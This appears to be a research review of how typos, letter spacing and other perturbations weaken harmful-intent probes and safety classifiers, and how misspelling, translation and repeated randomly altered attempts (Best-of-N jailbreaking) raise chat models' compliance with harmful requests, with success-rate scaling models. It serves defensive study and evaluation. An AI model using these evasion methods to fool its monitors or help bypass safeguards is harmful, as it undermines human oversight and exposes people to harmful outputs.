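The damage barely shows in the area under the curve (AUC), a common summary measure that gives the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC fell only from 99.80% to 99.25%. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports a more extreme example, a classifier with an AUC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful inputs at a 1% false positive rate.

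### One position or many

The linear probe's weakness comes from where it takes its vector, not from its simplicity. When David and colleagues trained a small neural network on the vector from the same position, the network lost 12.5 points, slightly more than the linear probe's 12.0.

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, reached a similar conclusion with requests placed inside misleading instructions, which changed the wording but not the spelling. Last-token probes on three models caught about 95% of the plain harmful requests but only 64% to 87% of the disguised ones. Making the probes up to 16 times wider barely helped on two models and worsened results on the third. Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. In all 279 missed prompts where the original request could be located, the probe gave a high score at the request itself, but the score had dropped by the end of the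 prompt.

An obvious solution is to combine many positions, which researchers call pooling. The main designs differ in how they combine them:

- A mean probe gives every position equal weight.
- An attention probe learns which positions deserve more weight.
- A MultiMax probe has several scoring units, takes each unit's highest score at any position, and adds these together.

Averaging scores across positions reduces the effect of errors at a few of them. If an error lowers the score at one of 20 positions by 8 points, the average falls by 0.4 points, while the score from a probe that reads only that position falls by the full 8.

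David and colleagues compared five probes on two patterns of errors. The clustered errors came from the main test and fell near the end of the message. The scattered errors put a neighbouring-key typo in every second word, which is far more than most people make and enough to change some of the chat model's responses. The table shows the points lost at a 1% false positive rate.

| Probe | Clustered errors | Scattered errors |
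|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small network, mean of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Any form of pooling nearly eliminates the loss from clustered errors. Scattered errors are harder to handle because they affect positions throughout the message. On these, averaging over the full message did worse than using the last token alone. The researchers explain that an average cannot give damaged positions less weight, whereas attention and MultiMax can. This is probably only part of the answer, because the mean of the last 16 tokens also weights every position equally, yet it lost just 4.5 points. The two averaging probes differ in how much text they cover and in whether a network transforms each vector first, and the experiment does not separate the effects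 of these differences.

Applying a last-token probe at every token and keeping the highest score doesn't work either. When Doda tried this, the probes flagged every disguised harmful request, but also every harmless prompt in a test set about sensitive-sounding subjects. A pooled probe has to be trained on whole messages so that it learns which high scores to ignore.

### Probes in deployed systems

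The large developers that have published their designs already use pooling. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The research used Gemini 2.5 Flash and informed the probes that Google deployed in public versions of Gemini.

The researchers' main difficulty was input length. They trained most of the probes on short messages, then tested them on very long inputs in which a harmful request might accompany several entire codebases.

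| Probe | Harmful requests missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest rolling average | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging a short request with hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens makes it disappear. Taking the maximum preserves it, but one misleading token among so many can then cause a false alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues used a probe in their further experiments that calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

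This design should handle typos well, because one damaged token has limited influence within a run and the probe can use a cleaner run elsewhere. That is an inference, since none of the team's test sets isolates typos. The team warns that probes are fragile when inputs differ from the training data. The chosen probe missed 42% of harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as stories, about twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when used as a classifier.

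A probe can also refer uncertain cases to a larger model. In the best arrangement tested, the probe decided the clear cases and sent about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the uncertainty margins were wide. This would help with a misspelled request only if the probe's score stayed in the uncertain range. If the typos lowered the score far enough, the probe would classify the request as harmless without consulting the larger model.

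*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Anthropic developed for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its linear probe uses activations from every layer and averages scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd token does not trigger it. The probe also scores the reply, so it may still catch a harmful exchange if the request contains typos but the reply is spelled normally. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues do not report a separate result for typing errors either. The 12-point loss comes from a last-token probe, so it is not an estimate for Gemini or Claude.

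### Training on typos or moving the probe

Some developers may want to keep a simple last-token probe. David and colleagues tested two ways to make one more robust to clustered errors.

In the first, they added a random mixture of typing errors to every training message and retrained the probe. In the second, they left the training messages unchanged but added a fixed text of about 30 tokens, called a suffix, after the user's message, and trained the probe on the vector at the end of the suffix instead. By that point, the effect of a typo in the message has had time to fade.

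| Probe | Caught, clean | Caught, with typing errors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| Trained on perturbed messages | 97.54% | 93.84% | 3.7 |
| Moved to the end of a fixed suffix | 99.26% | 98.65% | 0.6 |

Out of 1,000 harmful messages with typing errors, the retrained probe would miss about 62 and the one after the suffix about 14.

Training on perturbed messages recovered about 70% of the lost performance and did not reduce performance on clean text. But the developer has to guess which errors will occur. Even among individual kinds of error that had appeared in training, the detection rate varied from 93.8% to 98.0%.

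More examples may not remove the rest of the loss, because typos can also make the activations less informative. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied this in ten models with probes that separate true statements from false ones. They trained and tested new probes on each perturbed version of the statements, including versions with typos and extra punctuation. Accuracy still fell as the text became less like ordinary writing, so learning from clean text was probably not the probes' only problem. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was the least robust. Less informative activations may be one reason why retraining helped only partly, although harmful intent may behave differently from truth.

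Using the suffix doesn't require predicting the errors. It also puts the same words immediately before the probe's position in every message, which may be why detection improved on clean text too. The user never sees the suffix. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed, so the software can add the suffix, run the probe, and delete the suffix's results before the model begins its reply. Placing the suffix in a separate system message, outside the user's text, halved the remaining rotation.

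The suffix adds little computation. On one A100 graphics processor, it added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds to a batch of 32 requests. The batch increase was about a third of the original processing time for short messages and about 3% for the longest. Each request also needed 3.75 megabytes more memory.

The comparison shows a clear advantage for the suffix, but only for clustered errors. David and colleagues give no detection results for the suffix when every second word contains a typo. Distance from the typos should help less in that case, because half the words in the message before the suffix are damaged. They also did not test the suffix together with perturbed training examples or a pooled probe.

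The wording of the suffix also matters. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compared several suffixes on datasets the probe was not trained on. Asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the AUC by 3.8 points in Llama, 3.2 in a Gemma model and 0.6 in a Qwen model, which had little room to improve. Asking it to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well, but telling Llama to read carefully did not help. The request to classify seems to matter more than the categories it names. They did not repeat the typo test, so nobody knows whether the better wording also makes a probe more robust to typos.

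### Results on one model and on unfamiliar data

The rotation and its decay appeared in three model families, but David and colleagues measured detection on text with typos only in Llama-3.1-8B, using one layer. They did not test letter-spacing, which damages every word and so may resemble scattered errors more than clustered ones. But letter-spacing also changes the number of tokens, and they excluded such changes from their rotation measurements.

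The probe has a larger problem even when messages contain no typos. Its 97.4% detection rate comes from new messages in the same 29 datasets that supplied the training examples. When the researchers instead trained the probe on 28 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, it performed far worse. Across the seven datasets that contain both harmful and harmless messages, the last-token probe caught an average of 38.9% of harmful messages at a 1% false positive rate. At a standard threshold, it also flagged 99.6% of the 2,500 harmless conversations in a dataset about using software tools.

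*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) traces part of this drop to shortcuts. Many datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe can get the right answer by recognising the source of a message, for example by treating anything formatted like an office email as safe. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source dataset from the activations, and it was right 89% of the time. Across four models, the probes' AUCs were 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on familiar datasets than on unfamiliar ones.

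On the unfamiliar datasets, typing errors reduced the average detection rate of David and colleagues' probe by 3.5 points, from 38.9% to 35.4%. The loss was small mainly because the probe missed most harmful messages even without typos. On the two datasets where it still worked well, detection fell from 93.5% to 85.4% and from 82.4% to 71.2%, close to the original 12-point loss.

The suffix raised average detection on clean messages from 38.9% to 47.2%, but typos lowered detection by 4.5 points when the suffix was used. The suffix therefore improved the probe's detection on unfamiliar data but not its robustness to typos there.

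## Do chat models refuse less when a harmful request is misspelled or reformatted?

A few typing errors hardly change how often a chat model refuses harmful requests. Heavier misspelling changes more of its replies, but not consistently towards compliance. These findings come from sending each request once. Someone who sends many randomly altered versions of the same request is much more likely to get an answer, because only one version has to succeed.

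### Light and heavy typos

David and colleagues, whose probe failed on text with typing errors, also tested how the chat models themselves responded to such text. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts, each in three versions: clean, with a few typing errors near the end, and with a typo in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared each reply to a perturbed prompt with the reply to the clean one. It declined to judge the pairs for one harmful prompt, leaving 594 of the 600 pairs.

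The models interpreted the request the same way in 94.6% of pairs but gave equivalent replies in only 76.6%. Replies counted as equivalent if they matched in content, depth and the decision to refuse or comply. The table shows the share of equivalent replies.

| Model | Harmless, few typos | Harmless, heavy typos | Harmful, few typos | Harmful, heavy typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 50% | 82% | 63% |
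| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 68% | 88% | 76% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 92% | 74% | 86% | 63% |

Going from light to heavy typos changed the replies to harmless prompts more than the replies to harmful ones, so much of this effect is unrelated to safety. Of the 294 harmful pairs, about 70 had different replies, but the model's decision to refuse or comply changed in only 27, moving towards compliance in 15 and towards refusal in 12.

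In the audit, 15 pairs changed towards compliance and 12 towards refusal, a net change of three pairs, or one percentage point. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70% of the time, so the audit gives no good evidence that typos in general make models more compliant. Heavy typos may still do so, because David and colleagues found that the changes towards compliance came mostly from heavily misspelled prompts. But without the same breakdown for the changes towards refusal, the net effect of heavy typos is unclear.

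Some of the changes are also hard to classify. In one example, Llama gave a one-sentence refusal to a correctly spelled request for help breaking into a guarded building. When every second word had a typo, it refused again but then described the building's security measures in general terms. David and colleagues treat this as a failure of safety training, although another judge might call it a refusal with background information.

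### Larger tests and newer models

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) tested misspelling on a larger set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. It rewrote each request in 20 ways, including a misspelled version. It then collected one reply per request and measured the fulfilment rate, the share of requests that a model answered instead of refusing.

| Model | Clean requests fulfilled | Change when misspelled, in points |
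|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | +8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | +1 |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | +12 |
| Vicuna-7B | 35% | −2 |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | +2 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | +1 |

Misspelling raised the fulfilment rate by 3.4 points on average. With 440 requests and one reply to each, chance can produce differences of a few points, so only the increases for Gemma and the smaller Llama are clearly larger than chance would explain. Rewording the requests to be more persuasive had a much larger effect, raising GPT-4o's fulfilment rate by 52 to 65 points.

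These models date from 2023 and 2024. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, November 2026) applies the same 20 rewritings to newer models. It reports an average for six writing styles, including misspellings, slang, dialect and technical terms, but no separate figure for misspellings.

| Model | Original requests | Six writing styles | Five persuasive styles |
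|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 23.6% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6% | 39.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2% | 34.2% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 24.1% | 82.8% |

Averaged over six writing styles, including misspelling, restyling harmful requests raised the rate at which the three commercial models fulfilled them by at most 2.3 percentage points. The small open models were more sensitive. Misspelling alone could have had a larger effect than the average, but it cannot have raised GPT-5.5's rate by more than about nine points, because that model's highest rate under any of the 20 rewritings was 26.1%, for slang.

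The comparisons within each row are more informative than the rates, which depend heavily on the judge used to label answers as safe or unsafe. When Latif and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the commercial models gave unsafe answers to only 3.4% to 5.5% of the original requests. The study did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### Requests that become too hard to read

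A stronger perturbation can reduce harmful answers because the model no longer understands the request. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) measured this by sorting 10,500 replies into harmful answers, safe responses, failures to understand and unclear cases. One of its perturbations combined emoji with leetspeak, in which digits and symbols replace letters.

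This perturbation cut the share of harmful answers from 22.9% to 2.4%. The clean requests had produced 343 harmful answers, and the perturbed versions of those same requests had the following outcomes:

| Outcome after the perturbation | Replies |
|---|---|
| Failure to understand | 242 |
| Safe response | 67 |
| Harmful answer | 26 |
| Unclear | 8 |

Seven in ten of the harmful answers disappeared because the model misread the request. A test that counts every reply as either a harmful answer or a refusal would record this as a large improvement in safety. The harmful answers might return if the request were easier to read or sent to a more capable model.

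Any increase in compliance should therefore appear when the text is moderately damaged, so that the model still understands the request but no longer refuses it reliably. This means compliance need not rise steadily as the text gets more damaged.

### Does safety training generalise less widely than language understanding?

Such a middle range is plausible because a model may understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered. It learns language from an enormous amount of text, including misspelled posts, badly scanned documents and unusual formatting, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, most of them in ordinary spelling.

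Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) argue in *Adversarial Tokenization* that safety training lowers the probability of harmful answers to requests in canonical tokenization, but that this change may not fully carry over when the same text is split into different tokens. In their experiment with three small models and one harmful request, compliance generally rose with distance from the canonical tokenization.

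Translation provides a stronger parallel, although it replaces the words instead of changing how they are written. In *SORRY-Bench*, translating the requests into Malayalam, Tamil or Marathi raised the fulfilment rates of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemma-7B and both Llama 3 models by 20 to 60 points. The rates of Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat fell by 20 to 58 points because these models struggled with the languages. GPT-4o's rate changed by no more than four points. This pattern would be expected if the models whose rates rose understood the languages but had learned to refuse mainly in other languages, and if GPT-4o's safety training covered more languages.

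A model could answer an oddly written harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that the second failure is common in languages with little training data. In the study, three models still answered some harmful requests after an intervention that made them refuse more. A classifier had labelled 67.8% of these requests as harmful for Qwen and 50.3% for Llama, but only 6.3% for Gemma, so the second failure was common in two of the models and rare in the third.

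The hypothesis has weaker support for misspelled English. David and colleagues found that Llama's replies to heavily misspelled harmful prompts preserved the user's intent in 98% of cases but were equivalent to its replies to the original prompts in only 63%. As the hypothesis predicts, misspelling changed many replies even though the model still understood the requests. However, the hypothesis also predicts that the changes should mostly favour compliance, and the 15-to-12 split does not show that.

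Typos may be too familiar to models to reduce refusals much. Models usually reconstruct a misspelled word in their early layers, so the later layers may process something close to the clean request, and the model then refuses as usual. Safety training could therefore work on misspelled requests even if it included no examples of them. Letter spacing and noise inside words might reduce refusals more because they are less common in ordinary text, but none of these studies measured refusals of letter-spaced requests separately.

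A direct test would perturb harmful requests and harmless questions of similar difficulty to the same degree. If refusals of the harmful requests fell much faster than correct answers to the harmless questions, safety training would be generalising less widely than the model's ability to understand text. If both fell at similar rates, the simpler explanation would be that the model understood the perturbed text less well.

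### Could the changes be random?

A chat model can refuse a request once and answer the same text the next time, because it normally chooses each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which in principle gives the same reply every time.

In practice, a model does not always respond to the same harmful prompt in the same way. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 unaltered harmful prompts to four models and collected five replies per prompt at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose five replies did not all receive the same label.

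| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 20.1% | 22.8% |

The differences at temperature zero probably come from small rounding errors in the graphics processors that can change which token is most likely. Some come from the judge, which can give the same reply different labels. Latif and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran one OLMo model twice at temperature zero. Only 63% of its replies to the *SORRY-Bench* requests were identical, and the share of unsafe answers was 3.0% in one run and 3.9% in the other.

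David and colleagues also used temperature zero, and 9.2% of their harmful pairs changed between refusal and compliance. Comparing this with Larsen's 5% to 12% doesn't establish whether it is ordinary variation, because Larsen's figure is based on five replies rather than two, which gives more opportunities for a disagreement. If four replies have one label and the fifth has another, two replies picked at random will disagree only 40% of the time.

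Larsen's averages imply that two replies to the same clean prompt would disagree roughly 2% to 6% of the time at temperature zero. In 294 pairs, that would be about 7 to 18 changes, compared with the 27 that David and colleagues observed. Typos may therefore change the model's decision somewhat more often than rerunning the same prompt does, without clearly making compliance more likely.

Even this conclusion is tentative, because stability depends on the type of request. Larsen found that requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. Across all temperatures, 89% fell below his threshold for a stable decision, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none about self-harm. David and colleagues drew their harmful prompts from all three parts of HarmBench, one of which consists of copyright requests, so their sample may have had more random variation than Larsen's average suggests.

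The audit ran the clean prompts only once, and a second run would have settled much of this. A better design would collect several replies to each clean and each perturbed request, then compare how often the model complied with each version. It would also test small edits that keep the spelling correct, such as replacing a word with a synonym, because the effect of any change in wording could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of typos.

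Random variation is less of a problem for the averages in *SORRY-Bench*, even though it mostly used a temperature of 0.7, because random changes towards compliance and refusal largely cancel out over 440 requests. An increase of 12 points is therefore hard to attribute to chance, although a change in a single reply is very weak evidence of an effect.

### Many attempts at the same request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) showed that the attack success rate rises sharply as an attacker tries more randomly altered versions of a harmful request, even when only surface features such as spelling and capitalisation change.

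The reason is mostly arithmetic. Suppose each attempt at a given request has probability p of getting a harmful answer, independent of the other attempts.

1. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p.
2. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N.
3. At least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.
4. Requests differ in p, so the overall success rate requires an average over all of them, written E:

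success after N attempts = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N]

The average success rate on the first attempt is not enough to predict this number. For example, two sets of requests can both average 1% even though every request in the first set has a 1% chance of success per attempt. In the second set, a tenth of the requests have a 10% chance and the rest have none.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | A tenth at 10%, the rest at zero |
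|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0% |

After 100 attempts, the first model has given a harmful answer to nearly two-thirds of the requests. The second has answered almost every request in the vulnerable tenth but never answers the rest, so its rate stays at 10%. A test with one reply per request cannot distinguish the two models.

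A high success rate after many attempts also does not show that the perturbations caused it. Part of the probability p comes from randomness in the model's replies, so sending the clean request N times would occasionally succeed too. When Larsen pooled 20 replies per clean prompt over all temperatures, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. To isolate the effect of the perturbations, a study has to compare N perturbed attempts with N clean ones at the same temperature.

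Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful answers, and its errors are independent, a model that refuses everything will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each.

### How quickly does the success rate grow?

Testing every request thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer attempts. The simplest method estimates p for each request from the first 100 attempts and puts it into the formula. This can badly underestimate the risk from requests that rarely succeed. A request with a true success probability of 0.5% has about a 61% chance of producing no harmful answer in 100 attempts. The method would then set p to zero and predict that the request will never succeed, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is over 99%.

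*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by estimating how the success probability p varies across the whole set of requests. It assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The value of α largely determines how many requests have a success probability close to zero, and these are the requests that still fail after many attempts.

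For a large number of attempts, the model gives a simple rule in which C is a constant that depends on α and β:

share of requests still without a harmful answer ≈ C / N^α

This is a power law, so multiplying the number of attempts by ten always divides the remaining share by 10^α. For example, a Beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 99 also has an average success probability of 1%. The exact share without a harmful answer is 99 / (99 + N), so the success rate is about 50% after 100 attempts and 91% after 1,000. The 50% is between the 63% and 10% in the earlier example because the requests differ in vulnerability, but none is completely safe.

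The method that Feng and colleagues prefer starts from the success rate after n attempts, S(n), and uses only α to extend it:

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n / N)^α

If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies the remaining 40% by about 0.32. That leaves 12.6%, so the predicted success rate is 87.4%.

The researchers tested this on 159 harmful requests with two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini), three types of attack and two judges. Their predictions of the result of 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the simple method.

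The most relevant attack made random changes to letters and capitalisation. After 1,000 attempts, its measured success rate was between 88% and 98% across four combinations of model and judge. The Beta method's estimates of these rates were off by 2.8 points on average, compared with 19.0 for the simple method. Feng and colleagues also found that an attack that succeeds less often on the first attempt can overtake another after 15 attempts, so a ranking based on single attempts may not hold when attempts are repeated.

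### Does the growth follow a power law?

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the fixed exponent α. In his model, each request has a barrier E that determines its average success probability:

p = e^(−E)

A barrier of 4.6 gives a probability of 1%, and one of 6.9 gives 0.1%. The barrier combines the request's basic resistance with a part that changes randomly with each altered version and has less effect at higher temperatures. Across requests, the total barrier roughly follows a normal distribution.

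A bell curve contains very few extreme barriers, so it predicts fewer very hard requests, those with a success probability near zero, than the Beta distribution does. As the number of attempts grows, the unbroken requests therefore run out faster and faster, and the exponent rises instead of staying at α.

Biroli's measurements show such a rise in the exponent, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Ten times as many attempts would reduce the remaining share by only a fifth with an exponent of 0.1, but by 99% with an exponent of 2.

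He then fitted both models to no more than 100 altered versions per request and predicted the results for up to 10,000. On two Qwen2.5 models, his model's predictions for the share of requests without a harmful answer were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model's were off by a factor of about 1.7 on the 3-billion-parameter version and almost 2 on the 7-billion-parameter one. His model also predicted better than the Beta model with a stricter judge and on requests he had left out of the fit.

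Halder and colleagues found in 2026 that after enough attempts, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls exponentially, which is faster than a power law. Biroli argues that this can happen just because a test set is finite. He used 400 requests, and once all the easier ones have succeeded, the result depends on the hardest one. Its chance of failing all N attempts is (1 − p)^N, where p is its chance of success on each attempt, and this falls exponentially as N grows. When he repeated the calculation with fewer requests, the exponential fall began earlier, as this explanation predicts.

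The evidence favours a changing exponent, but it comes from a narrow set of experiments. Most added random noise to the input token vectors instead of altering the typed text. Biroli reports that the model's structure also holds for character changes, but the direct comparison with the Beta model used noise. He tested only open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The fitted barriers also depend strongly on the judge, since one judge marked 4.4% of the replies as unsafe and another marked 0.3% of the same replies.

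The dispute matters less for moderate numbers of attempts than the phrase "no power law" might suggest. On the smaller Qwen model, both approaches were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. They differed only once fewer than one in a thousand requests remained without a harmful answer, so an error by a factor of two would change the overall success rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The choice of approach matters more for estimating how many attempts the most resistant requests take to produce a harmful answer, and a developer may care most about those requests if they concern the most dangerous subjects.

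Neither scaling study tested a 2026 frontier model. Latif and colleagues did, but they collected only one reply to each version of a request. Their fulfilment rate of 19.3% for GPT-5.5 could mean that the model always fulfils about a fifth of the requests and never fulfils the rest. It could also mean that the model occasionally fulfils almost any of them, in which case repeated attempts would get far more requests fulfilled.

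## Which tests measure this robustness, and how far can their scores be trusted?

The basic method is an invariance test, which compares a system's decision on a clean text with its decision on a perturbed copy. The decision should stay the same if the meaning does. The scores depend heavily on how testers set up the comparison and grade the results. In one study of attacks on chat models, the same attack succeeded 96.0% of the time under one grading method and 2.7% under another.

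### How an invariance test works

Suppose a developer wants to test an input classifier:

1. Collect messages whose correct labels are known, both harmful and harmless.
2. Make a perturbed copy of each message, with one kind of change at a time.
3. Check that a reader would still give each copy the same label, and drop the copies that fail.
4. Run the classifier on both versions with the same settings.
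5. Count how many decisions changed, and in which direction.

Here is an invented result for 100 messages:

| | Perturbed: right | Perturbed: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Clean: wrong | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

Accuracy fell by one point, from 80% to 79%, but 15 decisions changed. The perturbation made eight correct decisions wrong and corrected seven wrong ones. If the eight new errors were missed harmful requests and the seven corrected ones were false alarms, the classifier has become less safe at almost the same accuracy.

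Tran found this pattern in real models on a set of science questions. Replacing words with commonly confused ones, such as "their" with "there", left every model's average accuracy almost unchanged but changed around fifty of each model's answers. The test compared the probabilities a model gave to fixed answer options, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

A count of changed decisions needs a baseline for comparison, because a borderline decision may change after almost any edit. The LessWrong study *In other words* argues that an alignment test cannot distinguish real behaviour from the effect of one phrasing unless it includes varied prompts as a control.

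### From CheckList to perturber

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, applied software testing methods to language-processing models. Besides invariance tests, it included tests in which the output should change in a known direction. For example, a model should rate a review as more negative after a complaint is added. HateCheck later used the same approach to test hate speech detection models.

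*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) added typos, extra spaces and lower-case text to a broad comparison of language models. It limited these tests to classification, question answering and retrieval because it is hard to specify how a long written answer should or should not change. It also left out attacks that search for the most damaging edit because they take too many queries.

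Of the two newer tools, Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, perturbs existing benchmarks and scores the models' answers, while Tran's perturber only produces the altered text. Tran's tool is meant to make studies comparable, because "typos" may refer to different edits in different studies. Its rule-based perturbations always produce the same output for the same text and settings.

| Tool | What it changes | What it scores |
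|---|---|---|
| CheckList | Edits chosen by the tester, including typos | Share of items that fail the test |
| HELM | Typos, spacing, case and similar edits | Worst result among the versions of each item |
| Brittlebench | 15 kinds of change, including typos, spacing, padding and paraphrase | Lost accuracy, changed rankings and variation between versions |
| perturber | 68 perturbations in 11 families | Nothing; the user supplies the model and the scoring |

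Neither of the newer tools, Brittlebench and perturber, measures whether a safeguard works. Brittlebench uses exam-style questions, and a developer using perturber would have to supply the harmful and harmless requests and grade the results. Both tools also barely cover letter spacing. Perturber can split words or insert invisible spaces, but its catalogue doesn't include putting a visible space after every letter. Brittlebench by default adds spaces after about one character in ten.

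### The 12% and 63% figures

The original Brittlebench paper's best-known result is that perturbations reduce accuracy by up to 12%. The largest loss in the March 2026 version, 12.83%, came from padding the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after it, rather than from typos. Typos, spacing and other word-level changes lowered the models' scores by an average of 1.6 to 5.5 points when the prompt contained no worked examples.

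A later version of the paper reports larger losses. Five quotation marks on each side of the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also included worked examples, accuracy fell from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing should score at least 20% on questions with four or five options, so some of the loss probably comes from replies in which the scoring program could not find an answer.

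The scoring also changed between versions. In the first, Romanou and colleagues scored the open models by the probability each model gave to each answer option. In the second, the models wrote out their reasoning and put the answer in a required format. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on clean questions rose from 48.7% to 78.5%, a much larger difference than any typo caused.

In the original paper, the 63% figure measures how often the order of six open models changes in any way, so one swap between two nearly equal models is enough. Tran describes it as the share of cases in which a single perturbation reverses the ranking of two models. That is a stronger claim, and it would mean that a ranking based on clean text predicts the ranking on perturbed text worse than a coin toss.

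Rank correlation is more informative because it also measures how much the order changes. It is 1 for identical rankings, and swapping two neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. With typos, the average correlation was 0.82 without worked examples in the prompt, about the same as after three such swaps, and 0.95 with examples. With line-break padding, it was 0.63 without examples and 0.74 with them. Typos therefore reorder similar models but seldom reverse a ranking.

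### How much variation comes from the perturbations?

Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score. They record each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, then split the variance (a measure of spread) into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part is large when some questions are much harder than others, and the second is large when results differ between versions of the same question. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

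In the invented table above, a message with one right and one wrong decision has a variance of 0.25, and a message with two matching decisions has a variance of 0. Decisions changed on 15 of the 100 messages, so the average variance within a message is 0.0375. Dividing that by the total variance of 0.163 gives a brittleness score of 23%, even though accuracy fell by only one point.

Perturbations accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These percentages are not the share of answers that changed. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the variation in the commercial models may come from rerunning the model rather than from the perturbation. They treat their figures as upper bounds and warn that a harsher set of perturbations would raise every score.

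### Choices that change the score

A tester who uses several perturbations can report the average loss or the worst one, and the choice can change which model looks more robust. The table shows the points lost without worked examples in the later version of Brittlebench. The last two columns cover six word-level changes, including three not shown.

| Model | Typos | Runs of extra spaces | Split words | Average | Worst |
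|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3 | 9.4 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 9.4 |

Qwen3-8B has a smaller average loss than Claude Opus 4.5 but a larger worst loss. This comparison is uncertain because there are only six benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval for the worst loss is 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 3.5 to 17.5 points for Qwen.

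HELM's worst-case score is stricter because it uses the worst version of each item separately. Suppose three perturbations each break five correct answers on a 100-item test, with no overlap. The average loss and the loss from the worst single perturbation are both five points, but HELM's method counts all 15 broken answers. The average better reflects what ordinary users experience, while the stricter score is closer to what someone could achieve by trying every version of a request.

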